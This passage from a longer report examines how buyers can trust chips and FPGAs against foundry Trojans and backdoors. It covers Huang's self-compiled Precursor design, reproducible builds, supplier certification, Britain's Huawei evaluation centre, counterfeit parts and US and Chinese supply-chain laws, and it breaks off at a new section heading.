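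Bellemare's preferred answer to the last problem is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, which the maker can neither predict nor control. The chip regenerates the key at each start, so it needs no fuses that someone could read under a microscope. This protects the key from a maker who wants to know it but builds the circuit as designed. A dishonest maker could instead install an ordinary key from its own records and claim that it comes from a physical unclonable function. Both chips would answer challenges in the same way, so the buyer would have to inspect the silicon to tell them apart.

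## Using an FPGA to avoid trusting the chip factory

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known for breaking the security of Microsoft's Xbox, has proposed that owners rely less on the factory by buying a blank FPGA and compiling a simple open-source processor onto it. The factory made the chip before anyone chose the circuit, so it could not have known where to put a Trojan.

### Why a published design is not enough

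Huang and Sean Cross built Novena, a laptop with published designs, and journalists described it as a more trustworthy computer. Huang came to disagree. In his Bunnie Studios blog post *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, he argues that open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware, because an owner cannot check that a chip matches its published design.

Experts can review a program's source code, and a hash lets each user confirm, just before running the program, that their copy is the one the experts approved. Chips have no equivalent of a hash. The best inspections destroy the chip or need a synchrotron, so the inspector examines either a different chip or the same chip long before its owner uses it. Between inspection and use, couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers can swap the chip. An attacker can also buy a product, alter it and return it to the shop for resale.

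Huang overstates the point a little. Anyone can search a published design for Trojans and mistakes, which removes the dangers of the design stage but leaves those of the factory and the delivery route unchanged.

He draws three rules from this. The device should be simple enough for its owner to check. The check should cover the whole device, because a trustworthy processor does not protect passwords if the keyboard records them. The owner, not the factory, should create the secret keys and seal the case.

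### A processor that the owner compiles

Huang's project Betrusted applied these rules to a pocket device for private messages, login codes and digital currency. It led to Precursor, which went on sale as a development kit. The keyboard contains only switches and wires, and the transistors that drive the screen are large enough to see with a cheap microscope. The processor runs on a Spartan-7, a small FPGA from the 7-series.

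The owner compiles the processor's source code into a bitstream. Because a bitstream is a file, the owner can hash it, compare it with someone else's and search it for features that the design should not use. The source also contains a 64-bit number called a seed. Changing the seed makes the design software place the circuit differently, so each owner can have a private layout.

Using an FPGA also avoids what Huang calls dark matter, the undocumented logic left in a chip when designers include spare circuits and switch off the ones they don't need. In a November 2020 post, collected in Bunnie Studios' *Archive for the ‘betrusted’ Category*, he explains that they do this because adding a circuit to a finished chip design costs about $1 million and takes about 70 days, while disabling one may cost $10,000.

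Huang estimates that, because of its flexibility, an FPGA costs perhaps 50 times as much as an equivalent fixed chip and runs five to ten times slower. Crowd Supply's *Precursor* lists a 100 MHz processor, 16 megabytes of memory and a price of $590, and compares the device's computing power to that of gadgets from about 15 years earlier. A Samsung phone that sold for $138 in Precursor's launch year had eight cores running at 1.8 GHz.

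### What a foundry Trojan would need to know

The A2 Trojan worked because its designers knew which wire held the processor's privilege bit. A blank FPGA has no such wire until a design is loaded onto it. Precursor's FPGA has about 31,000 lookup tables, so if the software placed the privilege bit beside one of them at random, a Trojan at a single table would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of being in the right place. For a 50% chance, an attacker would have to alter half the tables. Huang expects that such a large change would enlarge the die enough to show up on an ordinary X-ray.

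Real placement is less random than this, because the software keeps connected logic together and close to the pins it uses. An attacker who would accept any victim also has better odds, since with 31,000 owners, a Trojan in one lookup table would be expected to hit one of them.

*FPGA-oriented moving target defense against security threats from malicious FPGA tools* (2018) measures a related defence that combines placement constraints with a random choice among copies of parts of the design. The defence cut the rate at which Trojans hit their target by 60 percent and increased power use by 10.76 percent. The study covered attacks by malicious design tools, not a foundry, but the result suggests that shuffling a design makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

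Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University goes further than Huang, arguing in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (2019) that a foundry could at most make an FPGA-based computer stop working and could not make it work against its owner. This claim is too strong, because some parts of an FPGA are fixed. One of them, the configuration engine, handles every bitstream in decrypted form, and the foundry knows exactly where the engine is. A Trojan there could copy or change the bitstream.

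Precursor is exposed to such a Trojan because it stores its main secret keys in the bitstream, in lookup tables at a fixed position. Its designers fixed the position so that the device could write in new keys. The design also disables the FPGA's internal configuration port, and an owner can confirm this from the bitstream. But altered silicon could ignore that setting.

Huang chose the 7-series partly because other researchers had studied its key storage and encryption engine at the gate level and found no secret access mode. Their work is good evidence about the product line, but it does not cover the particular chip an owner receives.

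### Precursor's seal

Precursor's FPGA is also vulnerable to Starbleed. Huang's team tried one remedy that Starbleed's discoverers had suggested, wiring the board to erase the key during an attack. They found that an attacker could avoid this by leaving one command out of the malicious file (Bunnie Studios, *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*).

Huang concludes that Precursor resists tampering only as well as the glue over its memory chip and debugging port. The device comes with epoxy, which owners apply themselves after inspecting the board. While it is still wet, they lay a piece of tissue paper with their own drawing over it, so that they would recognise a replacement seal. The owner would notice if the device were stolen, but Huang expects a well-equipped laboratory to extract its secrets in as little as a few hours, probably by milling away the circuit board from behind.

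### Infrared inspection

Huang also developed the infrared method that Flashbots favours for inspecting installed chips. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes shining light with a wavelength of about 1,070 nanometres through the bare back of a chip and photographing the reflection from the lowest metal layer, using an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed. In one image, each pixel covers 1.67 micrometres, while a logic gate made by a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the method can count blocks of memory but cannot identify single gates.

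Huang proposes using it together with a self-test. A Trojan could detect an ordinary self-test and supply the expected answers, but it would need extra circuitry to do so. If the test mixes data from normal operation into its result, the Trojan must store that data too, and each stored bit makes it larger. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough to make it visible at 28 nanometres, but he had not tested this. Some Trojans, such as swapped cells and altered doping, add no circuitry.

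The method needs an uncovered chip, but Flashbots points out that owners who inspect their own device can add epoxy afterwards. A remote customer who relies on someone else's inspection has no solution this simple.

### Baochip-1x

In 2026 Huang returned to fixed silicon. Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a security chip made by TSMC on a 22-nanometre process. Its main processor is descended from Precursor's and runs at 350 MHz. Huang could afford the chip because the company Crossbar let him put his processor cores in unused space on one of its own chips. He wrote in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026) that boards carrying the chip left the factory on 26 June.

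The change gives up the main advantage of the FPGA, because TSMC receives the finished layout and could in principle locate the privilege bit. The owner has to rely on inspecting the chip, which comes in a package that suits infrared imaging. According to Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, the number of memory blocks visible in infrared matches the number in the published source. This rules out a large hidden memory, which malicious code could use to escape a check of everything stored on the chip.

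Baochip-1x is also only partly open. Huang has published the circuits that compute on data, but the USB interface, the clock, the voltage regulators and the framework that connects the blocks remain closed. He compares these parts to wires, because data should pass through them unchanged, but concedes that he cannot rule out a backdoor in them. The comparison is weakest for the connecting framework, because keys may pass through it. The chip also contains the Arm processor that Crossbar uses, which is switched off. Huang criticised this kind of unused circuit in 2020, although he discloses this one.

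Because the source is public, a reader was able to examine the encryption circuit and ask whether its protection against attackers who measure power consumption was outdated. Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed that circuit, and that his own software uses a different protection.

### Open tools and reproducible builds

An owner who compiles a processor has to trust the compiler. Betrusted's build instructions from July 2022 require Vivado, AMD's proprietary design software, so Precursor's owners could read all of the device's source code but not the program that turned it into a bitstream.

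Kim (2026), in *Open FPGA & RISC-V Development 2026 Deep Dive*, lists complete open toolchains for Lattice's iCE40 and ECP5 families and for some Gowin parts. Mender Hub's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* describes one for the Zynq-7000, a relative of the 7-series. Every stage is deterministic, so anyone who uses the same source and tool versions gets a byte-for-byte identical file.

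This makes a reproducible build possible. Two people compile the same source with the same seed on separate computers and compare the hashes of their bitstreams. A mismatch may mean that an intruder altered one person's tools. An owner who wants a private layout can repeat the build on a second computer without revealing the seed.

Two copies of the same malicious compiler produce the same malicious bitstream, so matching files do not show that the compiler is trustworthy. Cahill and colleagues (2021) address this by using equivalence checking, with a mix of commercial and open tools, to compare the finished bitstream with the original design.

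A malicious compiler can also hide from people who read its source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles its own clean source code, so the backdoor survives in every new version. Somlo (2023), in *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*, explains a defence devised by David Wheeler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source twice, once with the suspect compiler and once with an unrelated one. The two resulting programs will differ in their bytes but should behave identically.
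2. Use each of those programs to compile the same source again. The two new programs should now match bit for bit.

A mismatch exposes the backdoor, unless both original compilers contain the same one.

Somlo wants a computer that can build everything it runs on, including its own circuits. His machine has a 50 MHz processor on an ECP5 FPGA and 512 megabytes of memory. *Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (Somlo, 2023), a recording of four and three-quarter hours, shows it running Linux, installing the open design tools and compiling a bitstream for its own board. That bitstream only blinks some lights and is far simpler than the one that defines the computer. In 2023 the larger FPGAs that could hold a faster machine still needed the proprietary tool Vivado.

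The process also has to start on an existing computer. Somlo (2019), in *Field Stripping a Weapons System*, uses an ordinary PC to check the C compiler with Wheeler's method and build the first set of tools. A Trojan in that PC's processor could interfere with both steps.

### Trusted execution environments on an FPGA

*BYOTEE* (Armanuzzaman and Zhao, 2022) applies the same idea to trusted execution environments. Intel's and Arm's versions are fixed in proprietary silicon and share a processor with untrusted software. BYOTEE instead builds a separate small processor in the FPGA for each protected program, with its own memory and connections. Since the programs share no processor, information cannot leak between them through a shared cache. The system can also report hashes of the bitstream, the firmware and the program to a remote customer.

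Users then have to trust the FPGA's configuration circuits and the tools that verify the design, but not a whole commercial processor. The prototype falls short of this because it uses MicroBlaze, a proprietary processor design from Xilinx. It also assumes that secure boot works and that nobody can read out the FPGA's contents. Armanuzzaman and Zhao acknowledge that researchers have read out FPGA contents, and attribute this to implementation bugs.

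### When each side is right

The researchers who added Trojans to OpenTitan's bitstream advise using an FPGA as a trust anchor only where its owner can rule out such changes. They and Huang consider different attackers, which explains the apparent contradiction.

Huang assumes an attacker who works before delivery, in the factory or the supply chain, and does not know who will buy the chip or what they will load onto it. The owner inspects the device, compiles the processor, seals the case and then carries the device around. Against that attacker, a self-compiled processor is better than a fixed chip, which the owner would have to accept as made.

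The OpenTitan researchers assume an attacker who can reach the device once it is in use. For a router in an unattended cabinet, a fixed chip is safer in one respect, because an intruder cannot change its circuits by replacing a file, as was possible with Cisco's Trust Anchor. Keeping an FPGA's layout private helps little, since someone who can read the bitstream can work out where everything is. Huang accepts much of this when he says that someone who steals a Precursor will be able to extract its secrets.

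Neither approach suits a customer who rents a computer, because the operator holds the device and may be the attacker. The customer cannot inspect or seal the device and has to rely on the FPGA maker's bitstream protection.

### Why this does not extend to AI accelerators

Huang's method relies on keeping the device simple, but AI accelerators have to do a great deal of arithmetic. One of the largest FPGAs in Armanuzzaman and Zhao's comparison, an Intel Agilex that cost about $10,000 in 2022, has 8,528 arithmetic blocks. If each block did two 16-bit multiplications and two additions per cycle at an optimistic 750 MHz, the chip would perform about 26 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion, nearly 40 times as many.

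Those arithmetic blocks are also fixed circuits, so the foundry knows what each one does, though not which part of a model it will handle. Building the arithmetic from lookup tables instead would hide more from the foundry but run even slower.

Weber, Reith and colleagues (2018), in *Sovereignty in Information Technology*, suggest running a small trustworthy system beside a fast conventional one. An FPGA beside a GPU could hold keys or approve jobs, as WADJET's gate does, but it could check the GPU's answers only by repeating the work. At a fortieth of the GPU's speed, it could recheck about one job in 40. If a Trojan altered 100 answers, the FPGA would have about a 92 percent chance of rechecking at least one, but it would probably miss a single altered answer.

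## Relying on the company that makes the chip

Most buyers of AI accelerators can neither build a substitute on an FPGA nor recheck the accelerator's work, so they rely on its maker. They can still ask for evidence about that company, such as who owns it and can give its managers orders, and how many people its internal controls require to change a design or sign firmware. Its handling of reported flaws is partly on the public record. Outside auditors can check some of its claims, and liability gives it a financial reason to honour them.

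All this is axiomatic evidence, which concerns the maker rather than the chip, and its quality varies. Nvidia's public denial that its chips contain backdoors is weak evidence, since a company that had installed one would probably deny it too. Responses to flaws are more informative, because outsiders can check what the company did and when, though a company that promptly repairs accidental flaws may still keep quiet about a deliberate one. Xilinx confirmed Starbleed the next day, while Nvidia promised no fix in its reply on GPUBreach. AMD replied that optical probing falls outside its threat model, which at least let owners know they would have to handle such attacks themselves.

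Levite (2019), in *ICT Supply Chain Integrity*, proposes that technology companies commit to creating no systemic vulnerabilities, repairing known ones quickly, and letting customers and governments examine their products. They would also tell foreign customers about any order from their home government that conflicts with the customers' own laws. Customers can check whether a company repairs known vulnerabilities quickly and allows its products to be examined. They have little means of checking whether it has created systemic vulnerabilities because, as Levite points out, a state's intervention may be technically indistinguishable from a flaw that the producer introduced.

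### Accredited suppliers for US defence

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the US Defense Department, accredits companies that design, manufacture, package, test or broker chips. Chen and Shen reported on DMEA's list of accredited companies in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* (September 2024). According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, these companies must document who has held each chip, prevent tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering and guard against interruptions in supply. DMEA assesses "the integrity of the people and processes".

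The requirement that programmes use these suppliers covers only chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. It therefore generally leaves out standard GPUs and standard FPGAs, even though the Javelin and the F-35 depend on FPGAs.

The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction in force since June of that year, allows alternatives. A programme may use a risk-based method approved by the head of its organisation, or "evidence-based assurance", which takes account of test results, security features, anti-counterfeiting practice and the use of an accredited supplier. The instruction also uses this phrase for accreditation itself, so "evidence" can mean a measurement of the chip or a background check on the people who made it. Vetting staff makes tampering harder, but it cannot show that a chip is free of exploitable vulnerabilities,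 including accidental ones, as the department's definition of "trusted" requires.

### Certificates, firmware reviews and parts lists

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The standard's seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product. At the middle and upper levels, evaluators also examine how the vendor protects its development sites.

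The laboratory does not test for threats that the vendor left out of the target. A certificate also covers only one version of the product, so an update can leave the customer running code that nobody evaluated. Evaluators also sometimes miss flaws within the scope of their evaluation. In 2017 researchers showed that certified security chips from the German company Infineon had for years generated RSA keys weak enough for an attacker to break.

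The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, runs a firmware review scheme called SAFE. The device maker hires a reviewer from an approved list, who reads the source code and produces a short signed report containing the firmware's hash. A data centre can compare that hash with the measurement in the device's attestation report. If the two match, an outsider has reviewed that version of the firmware, provided the hash really belongs to the source code the reviewer read. However, the maker pays the reviewer, and the scheme does not cover the silicon.

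A hardware bill of materials lists a product's components and their makers. A buyer could use it to check a server's motherboard for parts that should not be there. Server owners would have learned from an equivalent list for software that they depended on AMI's flawed management code. But the supplier writes these lists, and a list of the chips on a board does not show the licensed design blocks inside each chip.

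### Counterfeit parts

A buyer can choose a careful manufacturer and still receive something else from a distributor. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a fictitious company and applied in its name to join three online platforms that sell military-grade parts. Two admitted it, and none of the three contacted its invented references. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that 396 vendors, 334 of them in China, answered its requests for quotes. GAO bought 16 parts from among the lowest-priced offers, all from vendors in China.

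| What GAO ordered | Parts | What arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare or obsolete parts, by their real numbers | 7 | Seven suspected counterfeits |
| Real part numbers with dates after production had ended | 5 | Five suspected counterfeits |
| Part numbers that GAO had made up | 4 | Four parts that do not officially exist |

Nine of these orders were for parts that no honest vendor could have supplied. The other seven are a better test of whether genuine parts were available, and all seven failed. GAO warns that the sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are, and buying at the lowest prices probably increased the number of failures.

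The independent laboratory found that vendors had re-marked parts with other makers' logos and numbers. A solvent uncovered a different manufacturer's name on one part. Visual inspection flagged problems with all seven rare parts, but X-ray imaging did so with only two. These tests are meant to detect signs of reuse and relabelling, so a genuine chip with a Trojan in its circuits could pass all of them.

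The usual defence is to trace a part through every owner back to the factory, which works best when the buyer uses the maker's authorised distributors. This is difficult for old FPGAs because equipment often outlasts the supply of new chips. One of the parts GAO ordered went on final sale in 2001, but vendors claimed theirs were made later. Owners who need a Spartan II after AMD's last shipments in 2024 may also have to buy from brokers.

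Liability gives sellers a reason to check what they sell. In December 2011 Congress made defence contractors responsible for detecting counterfeit electronic parts and generally barred them from charging the government for replacements. This works for counterfeits because a laboratory can prove that a part is fake. Liability is harder to enforce for a disguised backdoor, because the buyer would have to find it and show who put it there. Commercial contracts also commonly cap what the seller owes.

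### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried a much deeper form of access in November 2010, when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury so that British specialists could examine the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work, and permanent staff needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. NCSC said it had agreed no similar arrangement with any other supplier. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported to the government each year.

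The centre mostly examined software, and none of its findings concern AI chips. But anyone who reviews GPU firmware would also have to show that the source code they read is the code customers run.

Confidence in Huawei fell as the centre learned more. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) judged that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, but its *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, could offer only limited assurance.

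**Build consistency.** From 2011 the centre tried to compile Huawei's source code and match the result to the software Huawei shipped, a check called binary equivalence. The first attempt failed because Huawei had supplied only part of the code. By 2018 the centre had matched one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that other products were hard to match because Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different output from the same code, and components with identical version numbers differed. The centre could not be sure it was examining the code that ran in British networks.

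The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) recorded eight matched builds by the end of 2019. NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved it through a special project outside its normal release process. Even a perfect match shows only that reviewers have the right code, which may still be insecure.

**Code quality.** The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. The newer one had six but still appeared to include code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. On one circuit board that handles untrusted traffic, about one in eight direct calls to common memory and text functions used an unsafe variant, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function's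 name so that it called the unsafe one. The oversight board suspected that some programmers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

In 2013 Huawei published a description of a central store that managed the lifetime of third-party code. But when NCSC had engineers query the live development database in 2018, it found an unmanageable number of permitted OpenSSL versions, a problem that an audit of Huawei's written policies might have missed.

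The board's assurance was limited because it rested on familiarity with particular equipment. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and issues in 2018, so NCSC understood the defects in installed products fairly well and could direct Huawei to fix them in an emergency. It lacked this knowledge of new products, and findings about one product did not carry over to others because Huawei's teams worked differently. NCSC had also seen no credible plan for improvement. Huawei had promised $2 billion over five years, which the board described as an initial budget for unspecified activities. When Huawei repaired serious flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that could switch off other protections.

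NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but that judgement covers only the flaws the centre found. Bad code also gives attackers existing flaws to exploit and makes a planted flaw easier to disguise.

Ernst & Young audited the centre each year, but only for its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The audit did not cover staff competence, testing quality or access to the building and computers. For 2019 the auditors reported no major concerns, although Huawei had received three reports on low-impact issues before the British side did. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded progress on known problems but no overall improvement in quality. It also reported that a contractual matter had restricted which products NCSC could examine.

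American trade restrictions then undermined the arrangement. They delayed some of the centre's purchases of testing equipment, and Huawei began to replace American components, so the centre would need to do more hardware analysis. NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the security of Huawei's products because of how the sanctions had affected the company's supply chain. The UK government told 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

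### Why firms choose low cost

The centre needed about 40 cleared staff for a single supplier. Few chip buyers could ask for such access, and many do not pay for much simpler checks. The Atlantic Council explains this as a trade-off between cost, availability and security. Cost includes future expenses, such as price rises from a vendor the buyer can no longer leave. Availability suffers if an earthquake stops production in Taiwan, or if a government or manufacturer refuses to sell. Once a firm has made every free improvement, it can reduce one of these risks only by accepting more of another.

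Kidd, Lee and Schneier argue that FPGA firms put cost first because much of the harm from an insecure or unavailable chip falls on other people, such as drivers and telephone users. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that firms behave this way comes from an anonymous interview and a private round table.

The study also estimates that FPGA prices could rise roughly fivefold before Tesla's gross profit reached zero. This assumes that each car contains $950 worth of FPGAs, which looks far too high, since the average car contains about $1,000 worth of chips in total. With a lower figure, Tesla could absorb an even larger increase. Such a company therefore seems able to afford higher prices, but that doesn't give it a reason to pay them.

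Kidd, Lee and Schneier expect the pressure to grow as Chinese state investment makes FPGAs cheaper and, in their view, riskier. Apart from more research on verifying FPGAs, they want the US government to:

- collect data on the quantities, prices and suppliers of individual FPGA models
- have NIST write an audit standard for FPGAs
- stockpile critical FPGAs
- plan with industry for shortages

They also suggest voluntary certification and preference in government purchasing. With a shared audit standard, each customer would not have to create its own. A stockpile of chips would give owners of old equipment an alternative to the vendors GAO dealt with, but any flaws in the stored chips would remain.

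Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025) argue in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* that demanding certificates can reduce the number of suppliers, because a manufacturer with enough market power may decide not to obtain them. They add that certificates are limited in scope and cannot guarantee that hardware is free of vulnerabilities. The first problem is particularly serious for AI accelerators, where a buyer who insists on a certificate may find no seller, although a cloud company that orders chips in very large numbers has more leverage. Voluntary certification excludes no supplier, but it gives a dominant manufacturer little reason to take part.

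### A dishonest insider and a state order

Internal controls work best against one person acting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 engineers can each sign firmware and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt. If a release needs only one signature, the chance that at least one of them could release a malicious version is about 2 percent. If every release needs two signatures, an attacker needs two corrupt engineers, and the chance falls to about one in 5,300. This calculation assumes that one engineer being corrupt doesn't make another more likely to be, which would be false if an intelligence service recruited one engineer and then looked for a second.

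The second engineer must also recognise the malicious change, which a capable insider would disguise as an ordinary mistake. One more mistake would attract little attention in code as poor as Huawei's, so the other evidence about a company is more useful when its engineering is good.

A state order defeats these controls more directly, because managers can instruct both engineers to sign. The firmware then carries a valid signature, and the records stay inside the company. Accreditation helps only if the accrediting government is not the one giving the order. DMEA's vetting may reassure the Pentagon, but it also shows foreign buyers how closely the supplier works with the US government. Levite's proposed duty to tell customers about conflicting orders fails wherever the law forbids the company to tell them.

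Letting outsiders read the source code and repeat the build protects better against both threats. A malicious change would have to appear in the code that reviewers read, or the shipped firmware would not match that code. Reviewers could still miss a well-disguised change, and the method does not check the chip hardware. A company could also send altered firmware to a single customer, who would notice only by comparing its hash with one published by an outside reviewer.

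## Laws that decide which suppliers may be used

Even an honest company with strict internal controls has to obey its government. Several governments now exclude foreign suppliers on the argument that trust in a supplier is limited by what its government can order it to do. For a chip maker, the risk depends largely on what an order can demand, because altering a design or signing malicious firmware is far more serious than handing over customer records. It also depends on whether the company can contest the order in court or tell its customers about it.

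### Chinese law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law also requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. It does not mention backdoors, chips or firmware.

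It is therefore an inference that the duty to cooperate under Article 7 extends to altering a product. Lawyers for Huawei argued in a 2018 filing to the US Federal Communications Commission that Chinese law gives nobody the power to make a manufacturer plant a backdoor. Critics reply that the wording is broad and that a company could not realistically refuse, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The point about the courts is stronger, and it would still hold if China repealed Article 7. But it is about what the state could do, and is not evidence that the state has had any chip altered.

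A more specific regulation, in force since 1 September 2021, requires companies that supply hardware or software in China to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. It also bars anyone from passing an unpublished vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the product's supplier.

The regulation does not provide for intelligence agencies to exploit these reports. Microsoft inferred in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the regulation was probably helping those agencies, because Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws in its first full year. The timing is consistent with this, but the rise could have other causes. Even if Microsoft is wrong, the reporting deadline creates a risk because firmware fixes often take months and silicon flaws such as Starbleed cannot be patched, so the ministry learns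 of vulnerabilities while customers are still exposed.

### American and allied law

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government surveil foreigners abroad and order communications providers to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary". In April 2024 Congress renewed the section for two years and extended it to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to hand over data they control when they receive a valid US legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad.

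Neither law plainly covers a company that only sells chips. They matter more to someone in Frankfurt who rents GPUs from an American cloud company. As in China, the idea that "assistance" could include altering firmware is an inference. The FBI came close to testing a similar question in 2016, when it used an older statute to obtain an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a locked iPhone. It dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

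Apple could fight that order publicly, which a Chinese company probably could not do at home. But Section 702 directives are secret, and a provider can challenge one only before a special court. This does little to reassure foreign customers, because the section allows the government to target only foreigners.

Levite cites other compulsion laws, including a Russian one that obliges companies to give decryption keys to the security service and a 2018 Australian amendment that many people read as permitting forced backdoors. The Australian act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but lawyers dispute what that covers. One of the best-known cases of a state pressing a company to weaken a product involves Britain, an American ally. In February 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data, and Apple then withdrew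 its strongest cloud encryption from British customers.

A state may not need the maker's cooperation to compromise hardware. The Snowden documents describe agents tampering with parcels in transit, which rules about a supplier's home country do not prevent.

### Section 889

Several US purchasing laws restrict which suppliers may be used. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 names the telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE and three Chinese suppliers of cameras and radios. According to Mondaq's *Section 5949*, Part A bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from these companies, and Part B bars them from contracting with any company that uses the equipment, even in offices that do no government work. Part A took effect in August 2019 and Part B a year later.

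The law remains in force, and the government is revising the rules that implement it. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the purchasing rules, proposed in June 2026 to put Section 889 and several similar bans in one place. The proposal would set one standard of inquiry and a 72-hour reporting deadline for all of them, and clarify what counts as "use".

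Section 889 targets equipment and does not always cover a chip inside another company's server. In September 2022 Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn tried to add three Chinese chip companies to it. Congress instead passed a separate ban that December, as Section 5949 of the next defence act.

### Section 5949 and the proposed rule

The three companies are SMIC, a foundry; CXMT, which makes DRAM; and YMTC, which makes the flash memory used for storage. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The government can extend it to other companies that it finds to be owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the government of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country it designates.

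The statutory deadline for a final rule was 23 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *'(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May'* (2024). The Council published a proposed rule on 17 February 2026, but no final rule was publicly known by early December. The statute sets the ban's starting date, so the delay gives contractors less time to prepare but does not postpone the ban.

The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) sets out two prohibitions:

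- **Part A:** agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include a chip from a listed company.
- **Part B:** for critical systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks, agencies also may not buy a product that uses another product containing such a chip. One example is a ground station that controls a drone with a listed chip inside.

The National Law Review points out that Part B is narrower than its counterpart in Section 889 because contractors may still use listed chips in their own business. Part A is very broad, covering off-the-shelf goods and even the smallest purchases.

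The definition covers anything a listed company "designed, produced, or provided", so it would include any Huawei Ascend AI accelerators that SMIC makes. The Atlantic Council reports that most current FPGAs use 16- to 28-nanometre processes, and that China is adding capacity in older processes. It would be illegal for agencies to buy an American FPGA made by SMIC, but legal to buy the same FPGA made by another Chinese foundry until the government listed that foundry.

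Before bidding, a seller must make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products and certify the result. If it does not know where a chip came from, it must ask its supplier to inquire and certify. It may rely on the supplier's answer unless it has reason to doubt it, and nobody has to commission an audit. The Council's estimates work out to about 12 hours a year for each of 45,900 main contractors and four for each of 229,500 subcontractors. That is enough time to read suppliers' declarations but not to open and inspect many products.

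The Council decided not to require proof such as a hardware bill of materials, because few electronics companies use them yet and because of the cost. It expects the penalties for a false certificate to deter cheating. Even without that requirement, it estimates that the rule will cost business and government $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years.

Some chip designers that buy from listed companies must tell their private customers which products contain the chips. This duty covers purchases from SMIC and from companies the government adds later, but not purchases from CXMT or YMTC.

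### A server with a Chinese memory chip

In February 2028, a dealer could realistically offer a US agency a server with an American processor and American-brand memory modules that contain DRAM chips made by CXMT. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) puts CXMT's share of global DRAM revenue at 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT's president expected a new server memory module by the end of 2026.

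The dealer asks the server maker, which asks the module brand. If the brand names CXMT, the dealer must disclose this with its offer and state what the chips do and whether alternatives exist. Officials then decide whether an exception applies, seek a waiver or choose another bidder. A waiver lasts up to two years, and the agency must show that no compliant product is available when needed at US market prices or at a price it can afford. A general rise in memory prices would probably not justify a waiver, but a shortage might.

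If the brand wrongly certifies that the chips are Korean, the dealer may rely on that certification and sell the server. A dealer who later learns the truth has 72 hours to report it, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Because the dealer did not make the server, a timely report protects it from civil liability.

Small changes to the facts change the result.

| Change | Result under the proposed rule |
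| --- | --- |
| The agency bought the server in November 2027 | It may keep the server and fit replacement CXMT modules |
| The chips come from a Korean company's factory in China | The ban does not apply |
| A contractor uses the server in its own office | The ban does not apply |
| The server has no CXMT parts, but in a weapons system it uses a storage unit that does | Part B forbids buying the server |
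| The server is a commercial product and has no alternative source | The agency may buy it until 23 December 2028 |

The first two rows show that the rule tracks technical risk only loosely, since it allows a module in an old server but forbids the same module in a new one. The law applies to chips based on which company made them, regardless of where the factory is, although people describe it as a ban on Chinese chips.

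### Exclusion by order

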